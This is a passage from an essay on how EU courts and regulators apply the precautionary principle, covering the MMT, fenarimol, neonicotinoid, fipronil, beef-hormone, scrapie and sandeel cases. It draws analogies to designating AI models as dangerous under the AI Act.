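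Kokott also reasoned that researchers had studied MMT far more than the alternatives, and that different scientific information justifies different precautionary measures. But if regulators restrict the substance with the most studies, producers may do better with one that nobody has examined. Kokott argued, however, that a provisional restriction gives a producer a reason to investigate its product, since good results may lift the restriction, whereas a producer has a reason to obstruct research if the authorities must prove the danger first. That incentive applies to MMT's producers, but not to the maker of an unstudied rival unless some other rule forces it to produce data. The EU's chemicals legislation did so here, because anyone who wanted to sell CMT would have had to register it first.

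Consistency concerns how severe a measure is compared with measures in equivalent areas where the data are complete. If regulators require gloves and a warning label for a solvent they know damages the liver, they need a special reason to ban a solvent that only might damage it.

Neither of the 2010 judgments applied this comparison. Jääskinen (2010) came closest in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jääskinen delivered on 15 July 2010*, which compared fenarimol's conditions with those the Commission had imposed on five other pesticide substances on the same day and found nothing exceptional about fenarimol's conditions. This suggests that the Commission had not singled Gowan out, but it does not meet the Communication's standard, because Jääskinen did not ask whether the data on the other five were complete. If those data had the same gaps, all six sets of restrictions could have been too strict.

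The comparison would be difficult for AI models too, because no one has fully measured the dangers of any comparable model. A designator could instead look at how governments treat things other than AI that give a novice similar help, such as technical manuals or laboratory services. Designators who demanded much more of a model would need to explain what makes it different.

### Why judges rarely overturn a measure

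Judges apply every part of the proportionality test leniently. According to Kokott, a measure fails only if it is manifestly unsuitable, if a less burdensome measure would clearly work as well, or if its burdens are clearly out of proportion to its aims. A company therefore loses if it shows only that a milder measure would probably have been enough.

One reason for this restraint is that lawmakers can draw on the expertise of officials, scientists, interest groups and the public more than a court can. Another is that the treaties make the EU's political institutions responsible for weighing health against trade. Their discretion covers the choice of measure and, to some degree, the finding of the basic facts.

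Scientific uncertainty widens the discretion further. Jääskinen considered risk assessment fairly objective when scientists have an established and undisputed method, but thought it involves discretion when they have none, as with fenarimol's effects on hormones. In his view, the Commission's directive could have been invalid only if it flagrantly conflicted with a report that used an undisputed method and left no room for scientific uncertainty. But with such a report, the Commission would not have needed the precautionary principle. On this approach, a company can hardly ever defeat a precautionary measure by arguing that it conflicts with the science.

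Courts are also less lenient with national governments than with the EU, especially when those governments restrict goods that are lawfully on sale elsewhere in the EU. Kokott explains that if one member state admits a product, the others must assume that state has assessed the risk, so they need better grounds to keep the product out. When the EU regulates a risk for all its members at once, there is no such assessment to respect.

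The EU's lawmakers have the most freedom. Afton relied on the antibiotics judgments and *Artegodan*, which require evidence that raises reasonable doubt. Kokott answered that those cases concerned decisions made under legislation with its own scientific requirements, and that lawmakers acting directly under the treaties face no such requirements. The Court of Justice had accepted a law that kept food supplements out of free trade until European scientific authorities had enough data to support a favourable opinion. If Kokott is right, AI companies would find it much harder to challenge the thresholds that lawmakers wrote into the AI Act than a Commission decision to designate a particular model.

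### Fifteen applications compared

Garnett and Parsons examined whether EU institutions apply the precautionary principle consistently. They searched the EU's legal database for the phrase "precautionary principle" and found it in 40 directives, 32 regulations, 41 regulatory decisions and 109 judgments. From these they selected 15 cases for close reading: four directives, four regulations, three regulatory decisions and four judgments. They rated each application as weak, moderate or strong, based on how severe the feared harm was, how much evidence the authority required, and how strict the measure was, including whether it provided for review.

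Garnett and Parsons rated three of the eight pieces of legislation as strong, three as moderate and two as weak. The 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms was one of the strong ones, because producers must show through field testing that their product is safe. A 2013 directive on offshore oil and gas was one of the weak ones. It requires operators to reduce the risk of a major accident until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Garnett and Parsons classed the possible harm as severe in both cases, so severity alone cannot explain the difference.

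The seven decisions and judgments were more alike. Garnett and Parsons rated five as weak applications, meaning that the decision-maker demanded firm evidence of harm, and one as weak to moderate. They rated the seventh, the ban on British beef, moderate to strong because people might die. They attribute some of the consistency to judges following precedent.

Garnett and Parsons chose cases for what they could illustrate, so the ratings do not show how common each approach is. The pesticide company Syngenta paid for the research, though Garnett and Parsons state that the views are their own. Lawmakers may choose a different level of protection for crops than for oil rigs, so variation in the legislation is not necessarily inconsistency. The dangers of an offshore blowout are also fairly well understood, so the offshore directive is a doubtful example of precaution.

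A simpler explanation for the courts' apparent strictness is the choice of cases. Garnett and Parsons considered only judgments in disputes between member states and the EU. In three of the four, a national government was defending or seeking its own stricter rule, and it lost. In the fourth, the United Kingdom challenged an EU measure, and the court upheld it. Kokott's account would predict these outcomes, since judges demand more from national governments than from EU institutions. The courts would have looked much more permissive if the sample had included companies' challenges to EU measures, such as *Afton Chemical* and *Gowan*.

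### What an authority must still show

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, thought this lenient test had not constrained anyone in *Gowan*. In The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle*, he accused the court of paying "lip service" to its earlier case law. He argued that it had listed the conditions for precautionary action without checking whether the Commission met them, and had taken only a cursory look at evidence that policymakers, rather than the risk assessors, had gathered. He wanted judges to examine how the scientific process had led to the final decision.

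This is largely right about *Gowan*, since the court never compared 18 months with seven years. But judges still check how an authority reached its decision. In the same judgment, the Court of Justice said that judges must verify that the authority followed the procedural rules, stated the facts accurately and, as in the antibiotics cases, examined them carefully and impartially. Those facts must also support its conclusions. In *Afton Chemical*, the court added that the institutions must be able to show that they actually exercised their discretion, which means considering every relevant factor.

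In Kokott's analysis, Afton nearly succeeded on this ground. In December 2008 the company asked the institutions for the scientific documents behind the cap, but nothing it received contained scientific information about the risks of MMT. Parliament explained that its rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, held the documents. This did not persuade Kokott, because the rapporteur is part of Parliament. Judges normally assume that when institutions adopted a measure, they took into account the research they later describe in court, but Kokott concluded that this assumption no longer held. In her view, the cap survived this objection because a Commission paper from June 2008, which had circulated during the negotiations, summarised the health research in a page and a half.

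The Court of Justice was more forgiving. It held that Afton could not claim lawmakers had ignored the studies, because the studies were publicly available. That is a poor inference, since public documents often go unread. Kokott's approach is better, and it would have real consequences for an authority with nothing on file. Kokott also warned that lawmakers who entirely overlook the consequences of a rule may not have exercised their discretion properly. This objection did not invalidate the cap either, because Parliament had debated a full ban and must have considered the effects of losing MMT.

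Judges are just as deferential when someone complains of too little precaution. A French criminal court asked whether the EU's rules for authorising pesticides were cautious enough, and Paulini reports in *Fact or Fiction?* that the Court of Justice again found nothing that affected their validity. This makes it harder to argue that the courts simply favour restriction. They mostly leave the choice of measure to the institutions, whether that choice is strict or lenient.

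The practical risk for a Commission decision to designate an AI model would therefore be an inadequate record. The Commission would need to show which test results it had considered, what the developer had said about them, and why it thought the extra duties were needed to reach its chosen level of protection. A court would be unlikely to second-guess the Commission if it had considered lighter duties and recorded why they would fall short. The developer's best argument would be that the Commission had never considered them. A company that designates its own model does not have to satisfy a judge in this way, so outsiders can check its reasoning only if it publishes a comparable record.

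## Weighing the costs of acting and of not acting

An authority's record should include some account of the drawbacks of its measure and of doing nothing. On 17 May 2018 the General Court decided two disputes about insecticides that the Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees. The court upheld the restrictions on three insecticides called neonicotinoids, but annulled most of those on another, fipronil, because the Commission had never compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting.

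### What goes into the comparison

Under the Communication, an authority should compare the most likely good and bad consequences of its measure with those of inaction, including the overall cost to the EU in the short and long term. An authority that looked only at the first year would rarely act, because a restriction usually costs companies money immediately.

Doing nothing about a pesticide can do a lot of harm. The General Court's press release on the two judgments, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), cites an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation that 84% of the 264 crop species in Europe depend on pollinators. But restricting a pesticide can also do harm if farmers lose part of their harvest or switch to a more damaging product.

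The authority should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. It may also consider how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it, and it may decide to accept higher costs to protect health or the environment. Health carries more weight than economic considerations, as it did in the antibiotics cases. The Commission did not specify how much more, so two authorities with identical figures could reasonably reach different decisions.

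The costs are hard to weigh because an authority acting on precaution does not know how likely the harm is. Suppose a ban would cost farmers €10 million a year and would entirely prevent an accident that would cost €1 billion. On money alone, the ban is worthwhile if the chance of the accident in any year is above 1%. If scientists can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, the calculation does not show whether the ban is worthwhile. But the authority now knows to ask the scientists whether the chance is above 1%, and everyone else can see what it was prepared to give up.

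### Three insecticides and the evidence on bees

Neonicotinoids spread through a plant's tissues, so farmers can treat a seed before sowing it and the growing plant will carry the insecticide. In 2008 and 2009, misuse of products containing clothianidin, imidacloprid or thiamethoxam led to the loss of honeybee colonies. The Commission tightened the conditions for using these three neonicotinoids in 2010, and several national governments imposed their own restrictions.

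Three studies published in early 2012 raised a different concern, that doses too small to kill a bee could still harm its colony. Bozzini and Stokes summarise the results in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (2018). Honeybees exposed to thiamethoxam were less able to find their way back to the hive. Bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced 85% fewer new queens. Bees exposed to imidacloprid or clothianidin foraged less.

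The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticide risks for the EU, examined the studies in June 2012. It found that the researchers had used higher concentrations than bees normally encounter in the nectar of crops it had data on. It recommended further research at other exposure levels.

By then the Commission had asked EFSA for a new risk assessment, to be finished by 31 December 2012. In July EFSA warned that it might miss the deadline. The Commission kept the date but limited the task to the use of the three neonicotinoids in seed treatments and granules, so EFSA did not assess spraying.

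EFSA published its conclusions on 16 January 2013. It identified a high acute risk to bees from three kinds of exposure:

- Dust that drifts from treated seeds during sowing. This applied to all three substances on maize, cereals and oilseed rape (except thiamethoxam at the lower authorised rate on oilseed rape), and to imidacloprid and thiamethoxam on cotton.
- Residues in nectar and pollen. This applied to clothianidin and imidacloprid on oilseed rape, and to imidacloprid on cotton and sunflowers.
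- Guttation fluid, the drops of liquid that some plants exude and that bees may drink. This applied to thiamethoxam on maize.

EFSA also lacked much of the data it needed. It could not finish assessing honeybees' exposure to dust, contaminated nectar and guttation fluid, or the long-term risk to colony survival. It could not determine the risk to other pollinators, or the risks from honeydew (a sugary liquid that insects excrete) and from residues in crops later grown in the same soil.

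### What the Commission banned and what it allowed

National governments did not reach the majority needed for an opinion on the Commission's proposal, in the first committee or on appeal, so the Commission adopted the restrictions itself on 24 May 2013. It banned all amateur use of the three neonicotinoids, indoors and outdoors, and professional use on about 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape, soya and sunflowers. On wheat, barley and other listed cereals, it banned leaf spraying, as well as seed and soil treatment for crops sown between January and June. From December 2013, nobody could sell or sow treated seeds of the affected crops.

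Growers could still use the substances in greenhouses, spray many of the restricted crops after they had flowered, and treat the seeds of cereals sown in the second half of the year. The commissioner responsible had told national ministers in January that a total ban would not be justified, because EFSA had identified some uses that were safe for bees.

Bayer, which sold clothianidin and imidacloprid, and Syngenta, which sold thiamethoxam, asked the General Court to annul the restrictions. Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. The court rejected both actions entirely, partly because lawmakers had tightened the approval criteria in 2011. Under the new criteria, a pesticide had to expose honeybees only negligibly or have no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of their colonies.

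The companies complained that EFSA had been rushed, but the court found that about eight months was neither excessively short nor unusual. EFSA had finished before new guidance on testing was ready, and the companies said this was why it could not exclude so many risks. The court replied that waiting for the guidance would have delayed giving the Commission even an imprecise account of the danger. Bozzini and Stokes point out that a deadline also determines which evidence the assessors can consider, and they are right that setting one is partly a political choice. The length of the assessment belongs in the comparison of costs, because a longer assessment gives better information but leaves bees exposed for longer.

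The parties also disputed how much the restrictions would help. EFSA's figures showed a danger to individual bees, but the legal test was harm to colonies, which can survive some losses. The Commission said that losing more than 3.5% of a colony's bees was not negligible. Bayer cited a proposed limit of 7%, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the figure above 20%. The court accepted that nobody knew the right number and held that the Commission could act without it.

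The Commission also restricted some uses without direct evidence about them. It justified the ban on spraying by arguing that sprayed insecticide would spread through the plant much as it did from a treated seed. The court rejected part of this argument because the only study of movement from the leaves to the pollen concerned a different neonicotinoid that was less toxic to bees. But it accepted that spray could fall on the soil and enter through the roots. For thiamethoxam, EFSA had found a risk from guttation fluid only in maize, the one crop for which it had data. After a beekeeping expert explained that bees look for water early in the morning, the court allowed the Commission to extend the restriction to other crops that produce the fluid.

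### How little analysis was enough

Bayer and Syngenta complained that the Commission had not carried out the impact assessment that the Communication required. The General Court held that the Communication does not prescribe a procedure or a formal written report. The authority also does not have to calculate the costs precisely, since anyone who knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle. It only has to find out what good and bad effects, economic and otherwise, could follow from acting and from not acting, and take them into account.

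The court found that the Commission had done this in an internal note of 21 January 2013, five days after EFSA published its conclusions. Officials wrote the note to get the commissioner's approval for their proposals. An annex headed "Background information on EP, Industry, NGOs" reported the main results of a study the companies had commissioned, including its estimates of effects on the economy, jobs and the environment. It also mentioned that environmental groups wanted a total ban and that a study for the European Parliament recommended one.

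This was a very low standard. The Commission had not produced its own estimate of the costs, and the annex mainly summarised other people's views for the commissioner. The Commission also admitted in the annex that it had no complete overview of the products farmers could use instead. This was an important gap, because the cost of losing an insecticide depends on what replaces it. The court excused it, reasoning that national governments authorise the finished products and that there were too many of these for the Commission to check every crop and use across the EU.

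The court also relied on the fact that Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of the substances for several years without reporting any harm to farming or the environment to the Commission. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The court thought the Commission could take the governments' silence to mean that any harm was insignificant, because national representatives had discussed the restrictions with it several times that spring. Syngenta had the better argument, because a government that has banned a product has little reason to look for evidence that the ban was a mistake. The Commission could also have asked these four governments for their harvest figures.

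The court also considered only one effect of exemptions from the restrictions. National governments can authorise a banned pesticide for up to 120 days when farmers have no other way to control a pest, and several had done so. The court treated these exemptions as a reason to think the restrictions would cost farmers less than Syngenta feared. But each exemption also exposes bees to the insecticide again, so it reduces the benefit of the restrictions as well as their cost.

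The companies argued that the restrictions could harm bees. Farmers who could no longer treat their seeds might spray older insecticides in larger doses, and nobody had tested those products against the new criteria. The court agreed that the Commission should have expected some farmers to switch. But the companies had no evidence that the switch would be worse for bees. Their study dealt mainly with economic losses, and the only environmental effect it estimated was the extra carbon emissions if Europe grew less food and imported more.

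An authority should take this kind of argument seriously even when a company fails to prove it. The restrictions were meant to protect bees, so they would have been pointless if farmers had switched to something that killed as many. Under the Communication, a measure should bring an overall advantage in reducing the risk, and the Commission could not know whether the restrictions would do that without some idea of what farmers would use instead.

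Bozzini and Stokes note that the Commission's internal guidance had become stricter by the time of the judgment. In its 2017 Better Regulation Toolbox, the Commission calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle, and appears to interpret the Communication as requiring a formal one. An official who followed the Toolbox would therefore do much more than the court required in 2018.

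### Fipronil and the missing comparison

On 14 August 2013, the Commission restricted fipronil, which belongs to a different chemical family. Growers could use it only in greenhouses and on the seeds of leeks, onions, shallots and cabbage-family vegetables harvested before flowering. National governments had to change or withdraw their authorisations by the end of the year. A separate ban on selling and sowing most other treated seeds followed in March 2014.

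BASF, the producer, challenged the measures in *BASF Agro v Commission* (2018) and won most of its case. The court annulled the restrictions on use and the order to national governments because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting against those of not acting. This omission itself breached the precautionary principle. The comparison began as a recommendation in a policy paper, but the court treated it as a condition of a lawful precautionary measure.

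The ban on treated seeds stayed in force because BASF did not sell them, so the ban did not directly concern the company and it had no right to challenge it. According to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, the annulment made no difference to growers because BASF had decided not to seek renewal of fipronil as a seed treatment. The neonicotinoid judgment also had less practical effect because national experts had voted a few weeks earlier to extend those restrictions to all outdoor crops, as Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports.

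The neonicotinoid analysis was only a few paragraphs of background in a note to a commissioner, but it helped persuade the court to uphold that regulation. The court annulled most of the fipronil regulation because the Commission had made no such comparison. As far as a court will enforce it, the duty is close to a formality, which an official can satisfy by summarising the industry's complaints. But even a short summary makes the decision-maker read about the costs before deciding, and the Commission had not done that much for fipronil.

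An authority has to show that it made the comparison. The court does not require a formal report, but a document written at the time is the easiest way to show this. This matters most when the evidence of danger is weak. The harm of leaving a product on sale is obvious if it has poisoned hundreds of people, but if scientists only suspect a danger, an outsider cannot tell from the evidence alone why the authority thought the benefits of a restriction outweighed its drawbacks.

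### Bayer's appeal

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) and confirmed that an authority does not have to complete an exhaustive risk assessment, or wait for the results of studies already under way, before it acts.

A producer also cannot delay a measure while it fills gaps in the data. In the case the General Court decided in 2018, Bayer and the Commission agreed that the missing bee studies would take at least one or two years once the testing guidance was available. The court held that the public interest in acting immediately outweighed the companies' interest in having that time. The right to be heard did not change this, because the companies had been able to comment on both EFSA's conclusions and the draft restrictions. Bayer had submitted a further 1,000-page study with its comments, and the Commission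 was entitled to have its own staff read it without sending it to EFSA.

Earlier judgments had given producers a chance to supply missing information before they lost an approval, except in urgent cases. The General Court distinguished those judgments because the producers had started the procedures by submitting full dossiers. In the neonicotinoid case, the Commission had begun the review on its own initiative, and EFSA had already found risks.

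Bayer also failed to persuade the Court of Justice that the Commission needs stronger evidence to restrict a substance it has already approved. PAN Europe, a campaign group that intervened on the Commission's side, welcomed the ruling as support for restrictions under uncertainty. Bayer complained that the ruling gave the Commission near "carte blanche" to reopen approvals.

Bayer had reason to worry. A company that has spent years getting a product approved can lose much of its market because of gaps in data that nobody requested at the time, and it cannot insist on time to fill them. But "carte blanche" is an exaggeration, because the Commission must still consider the consequences of acting, even when it can act on incomplete evidence. The appeal did not concern fipronil, and BASF won for reasons unrelated to how much scientific evidence the Commission needed.

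### A fishing ban in two sets of waters

A dispute between the EU and the United Kingdom in 2025 raised a similar problem outside EU law. Sandeels are small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat. On 26 March 2024 the British and Scottish governments closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing to protect seabirds and the wider marine environment. Both had consulted the public the year before.

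British vessels already could not fish for sandeels, so the new ban mainly affected EU vessels, as the Scottish Parliament's researchers explain in SPICe Spotlight (2025). EU vessels, particularly Danish ones, had held almost all of the quota in UK waters, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025). The EU took the dispute to arbitration under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the treaty that has governed its relations with the United Kingdom since Brexit. This was the first case under the agreement to reach a full hearing.

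The Communication was among the legal authorities in the case file, but the tribunal had to apply the agreement, which requires each side to have regard to proportionality and non-discrimination when managing fisheries. The tribunal issued its ruling on 28 April 2025 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel*, 2025). The UK government reports that the tribunal found both closures consistent with the best available science and with the duty to have regard to non-discrimination. The tribunal also found that the Scottish decision was made with sufficient regard to proportionality.

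Two governments closed neighbouring waters to the sandeel fishery on the same day, both with adequate scientific support. The government responsible for the English closure, unlike the other, had not properly considered whether its ban was proportionate, which for a ban of this kind means weighing the benefit to seabirds against the loss to the fishing fleet. A summary by CMScoms places the fault in the decision-making process, and Scottish Legal News' *Ban on industrial sandeel fishing upheld by Permanent Court of Arbitration* likewise describes a procedural error.

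The consequences for the United Kingdom were limited. According to EU Reporter (2025), the European Commission said that the United Kingdom had to comply immediately and report its plans within 30 days. The British government said it would comply in good faith, but denied that the ruling obliged it to reopen English waters. If that is correct, a government that fails to weigh the costs of a ban may be able to weigh them properly afterwards and keep the ban.

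### Comparing the costs for an AI model

It would be sensible for the Commission to write down this comparison before designating an AI model as dangerous on precautionary grounds. The drawbacks of designation include the developer's spending on tests and security, and the loss to biologists or doctors if new safeguards make the model refuse their harmless requests. The risk of not designating the model is that, without the extra duties, someone uses it to help build a weapon. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of that, and the neonicotinoid judgment suggests that the Commission would not have to. A company that classifies its own model could make the same comparison voluntarily.

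The designator should also consider how users will respond to a restriction. If people who want dangerous help can easily switch to another model with weaker safeguards, restricting the first model may achieve little. Farmers, similarly, might have replaced neonicotinoids with older sprays. Some designations may still help, since the other model may be less capable or harder to use, but the designator should examine the alternatives before claiming that a restriction reduces the risk.

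Whether the designator should wait for better tests depends partly on whether the model is already in use. In the neonicotinoid case, the General Court observed that delay is unlikely to harm the environment while a substance awaits its first approval, because nobody is using it yet. The court was reluctant to allow a delay of one or two years for products already in the fields. By the same reasoning, a developer can test an unreleased model for another month without exposing the public to it, provided that the model is secure against theft. Once millions of people are using the model, another month of testing leaves the public exposed to any danger it poses, so there is a stronger case for adding safeguards first and finishing the tests afterwards.

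## What makes a measure provisional

An authority that restricts a product before finishing the tests should treat the restriction as provisional. In the Communication, this means that the measure depends on the state of the evidence. A provisional measure need not be short, and some have lasted for decades.

### An end tied to knowledge

The European Commission wrote that authorities should keep a precautionary measure as long as the data remain incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive and society still considers the risk too high. The authority lifts the measure if research shows that the product is safe enough. If research confirms the danger instead, the restriction no longer depends on precaution and can become permanent. A measure can also end while the science is unsettled if politicians decide to tolerate the risk or someone finds a way to reduce it.

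The Commission accepted that an authority might sometimes have to change or abolish a measure by a particular date, but it did not make a deadline part of the definition of a provisional measure. It is hard to predict how long research will take. If a ban lapses after two years and the necessary study takes five, people are exposed for three years to the unmeasured risk that justified the ban.

A temporary measure can last for years. The Commission imposed a temporary ban on British beef exports in 1996, allowed some exports again under strict conditions from 1999, and lifted the last special restrictions only in 2006.

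Where authorities do set an expiry date, its effect depends on whether it applies to a restriction or an approval. When a restriction expires, the product returns to the market unless the authority acts, but when an approval expires, as fenarimol's did after 18 months in *Gowan*, the product leaves the market unless the company acts. The cap on the fuel additive MMT had no expiry date, so it would continue if nobody acted on the Commission's risk assessment.

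A measure without an end date can stay in force after the authority has lost interest in the question. To prevent this, the Commission wanted research to continue and authorities to re-examine each measure in light of the results and the measure's effects. These duties are only guidance in the Communication, but trade law and food law make some of them binding.

### Four conditions in trade law

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers the rules that countries adopt against pests, animal diseases and unsafe food. Such rules normally need adequate scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, divided the article into four conditions in a 1999 case about Japanese fruit imports:

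1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases its measure on the pertinent information available, including what international organisations know and what other countries do.
3. The country seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
4. The country reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A country must meet conditions 1 and 2 to adopt the measure, and conditions 3 and 4 to keep it. If it fails to meet any one of them, it breaches the article.

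Japan lost a case over the conditions for keeping a provisional measure. Because it was worried about codling moth, an insect that attacks fruit, it required exporters to prove that their fumigation worked on each variety of a fruit separately. The Appellate Body held that Japan had not looked for evidence on whether varieties differed and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. The duty to review had existed only since January 1995, but the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. A reasonable time therefore depends on how hard the research is and on the nature of the measure.

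The European Commission reads the reasonable period as covering both the scientific work and the new risk assessment that follows it. It adds that governments should not be able to blame excessive delays on tight budgets or other political priorities.

The Appellate Body held in 2003 that evidence is insufficient under Article 5.7 when there is too little of it to assess a risk, and that remaining uncertainty is not enough. The case concerned another set of Japanese restrictions, these aimed at fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple trees. Scientists had studied the disease for about two hundred years, and there was plenty of evidence on whether harvested apples spread it. The Communication is broader, since it covers evidence that is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain. A food measure could therefore satisfy the EU's precautionary principle and still break WTO rules.

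The closest parallel in EU law is Article 7(2) of the General Food Law. It requires provisional measures on food to be proportionate and no more restrictive of trade than the chosen level of health protection demands. Authorities must review them within a reasonable period, which depends on the kind of risk and the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty. Like the SPS Agreement, the article sets no fixed period. It allows measures "pending further scientific information" but does not expressly require authorities to seek that information. This is a weakness, although EU food measures that affect trade must also comply with the SPS Agreement, which does require it.

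Neither text applies to AI models. By analogy, though, a company would be in much the same position as Japan in the fruit case if it moved a model into a stricter category because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and then ran no more tests.

### The ban on hormone-treated beef

Cattle farmers in the United States and Canada use hormones to make their animals grow faster on less feed. The EU banned the practice in the 1980s, and since January 1989 it has also refused to import meat from treated cattle. The United States and Canada took the dispute to the WTO in 1996.

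In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU because the EU had not based the ban on a risk assessment. The EU had argued that the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law, and had not tried to defend the ban as a provisional measure under Article 5.7. The Appellate Body held that the principle could not override the agreement's explicit requirement to assess the risk.

The EU did find some support in the ruling. The European Commission stressed in 2000 that the Appellate Body had rejected the idea that a risk assessment must quantify the risk or establish a minimum degree of it. The Appellate Body had also accepted that responsible governments commonly act prudently when people might suffer irreversible harm.

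The EU kept the ban past the May 1999 deadline for complying. The WTO then allowed the United States to retaliate with extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, and allowed Canada a smaller amount.

The EU commissioned 17 studies, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures reviewed the evidence on six growth hormones for cattle three times between 1999 and 2002. The committee considered one of them, oestradiol-17β, to be a carcinogen, but thought the data on the other five too limited to estimate the risk quantitatively. In 2003 EU lawmakers therefore made the ban on using these hormones for growth permanent for oestradiol-17β and provisional for testosterone, progesterone, trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, while the EU sought more complete information. The change made no difference to exporters, because all six hormones remained banned for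 that use.

In 2008 a WTO panel rejected the EU's claim that it now complied with WTO rules. International experts had managed to assess the five hormones, so the panel did not think the evidence was insufficient. The Appellate Body overturned that finding later the same year. It considered the panel's test too demanding and objected that two of the panel's scientific advisers had taken part in the assessments the EU was disputing. But it could not decide whether the provisional ban was lawful, and the question remains unsettled. In a 2009 deal with the United States, the EU kept the ban and opened a quota for beef from untreated cattle.

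The provisional part of the ban has now lasted more than twenty years. The EU has reviewed the evidence at least once, in 2007, when EFSA looked at newer research and found no reason to revise the earlier assessments. More troubling, the evidence may never become conclusive. To detect a slight increase in cancer from traces of hormone in meat, researchers would have to follow enormous numbers of people for decades and separate the effect from that of the hormones people's bodies make naturally. If a measure lasts until the data are conclusive, and no feasible study could make them so, the measure is permanent in practice. The authority should then admit this and defend the ban as a political choice about risk.

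### Who has to produce the missing evidence

A provisional measure's duration depends on whether anyone does the research, and the law does not always assign that research to the same party.

For products that need approval before sale, the company must carry out and pay for the research needed to assess the risk. The European Commission took the view that lawmakers may not authorise such a product until someone can evaluate its risk to human health with sufficient certainty, except in special cases for testing.

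For other products, an authority can decide case by case to make the producer responsible for providing the scientific evidence. The Commission presented this partly as an opportunity for companies with a financial stake to fund the research voluntarily.

Relying on companies to fund the research that could lift a restriction works only if the product is worth more to them than the research costs. A company with a profitable patented additive may pay for a five-year study. If twenty firms make the same cheap chemical, each would rather let another pay, and the study may never happen. The study then needs public funding, as the hormone studies did.

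When an authority reopens an existing approval, it must itself prove reasonable doubt about the product, as in *Artegodan*. It can then ask the company for data that might remove the doubt. The Commission did this in 2013, when it restricted the three neonicotinoids and told their producers to submit further information on bees by the end of 2014.

Outsiders depend heavily on an AI model's developer for evidence, because before release the developer is usually the only party able to test the model. A designator outside the company would need the developer to produce the evidence or give independent testers access. Voluntary research is a weaker solution for AI models than the Commission hoped it would be for chemicals. A developer that expects a reassuring result has good reason to run the test, but one that fears a bad result has reason not to, unless the stricter safeguards stay in place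 while the question is open.

### Tightening and loosening

New evidence can make a measure stricter. When the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013, it undertook to start reviewing any new scientific information within two years. In February 2018 EFSA published new conclusions that covered bumblebees and solitary bees as well as honeybees. It found that most uses of the three insecticides posed a risk to at least one of these groups. In May 2018 the Commission banned all use outside permanent greenhouses, including uses it had allowed in 2013, such as treated seed for winter cereals.

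A dispute about sheep and goats had the opposite outcome. Scientists feared that some apparent cases of scrapie, a disease related to BSE, might be BSE. EU rules therefore required farmers with an infected flock to destroy either the whole flock or the genetically susceptible animals. In 2005 scientists confirmed BSE in a French goat, which suggested the fear was reasonable. But by then laboratories had developed tests to tell the two diseases apart, and widespread testing of sheep and goats found almost no BSE.

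The Commission relaxed the rules in 2007, and again in 2008 with fuller reasons. If tests ruled out BSE, farmers no longer had to destroy the flock. Meat from the flock could be sold if animals over 18 months old passed a rapid test. France challenged this in *France v Commission* (T-257/07), arguing that rapid tests could miss infected animals and that nobody had shown scrapie to be harmless to people. EFSA had found no evidence of a link between scrapie and human disease, but said it could not exclude one. The president of the court twice suspended the relaxed rules on selling meat while the case continued.

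In September 2011 the General Court decided for the Commission. It held that judges must assess a relaxed measure against the new evidence, not the evidence that had justified the original measure. The Commission would have breached the precautionary principle only if the new level of risk exceeded what society was prepared to accept. The Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal in July 2013.

The Commission could relax the rules even if exposure rose slightly, as long as the remaining risk stayed within the chosen level of protection. It did not have to show that eating meat from these flocks carried no risk, or that the relaxed rules were as safe as the old ones. If authorities had to show zero risk before lifting a measure, every precautionary measure would be permanent. French officials, for example, could always have said correctly that no one had ruled out a risk from scrapie.

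The same reasoning would help a developer whose AI model has a precautionary designation. Good experiments in which novices gain nothing useful from the model could justify removing the designation, even though no experiment can prove that every possible user would fail.

### Pesticide approvals without an expiry date

EU pesticide approvals are also provisional. The EU currently approves a pesticide's active substance for up to ten years at first, and for up to 15 years on renewal. To renew, the company has to submit comprehensive, up-to-date data and show that the substance still meets the approval criteria. This arrangement errs on the side of caution, because the approval lapses unless the company meets these requirements. EU lawmakers are now debating whether approvals should expire at all.

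On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Food and Feed Safety Omnibus (Omnibus X), to end this arrangement for most substances. Approvals would stay time-limited only for substances the EU wants to replace with safer ones, substances that fail the normal criteria but are approved because farmers have no adequate alternative, and substances with relevant uncertainties. PAN Europe estimates that 90% of active substances would get approval with no time limit.

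Instead of routine renewals, the Commission would periodically consult EFSA and choose substances to re-examine. It would have to consider safety concerns, new scientific knowledge and monitoring data, and could consider requests from national governments. If the approval criteria or the data requirements changed, it would have three years to list the substances affected. It could still review an approval at any time.

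#### The case for the change

The European Parliament's *Simplification and strengthening of food and feed safety requirements*, an official summary of the proposal, says that governments and interested parties had repeatedly asked for faster and clearer procedures. The Commission argues that regulators could concentrate on really risky substances, and it aims to cut administrative costs by roughly 25–35%, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026). Supporters also expect safer products to reach farmers sooner.

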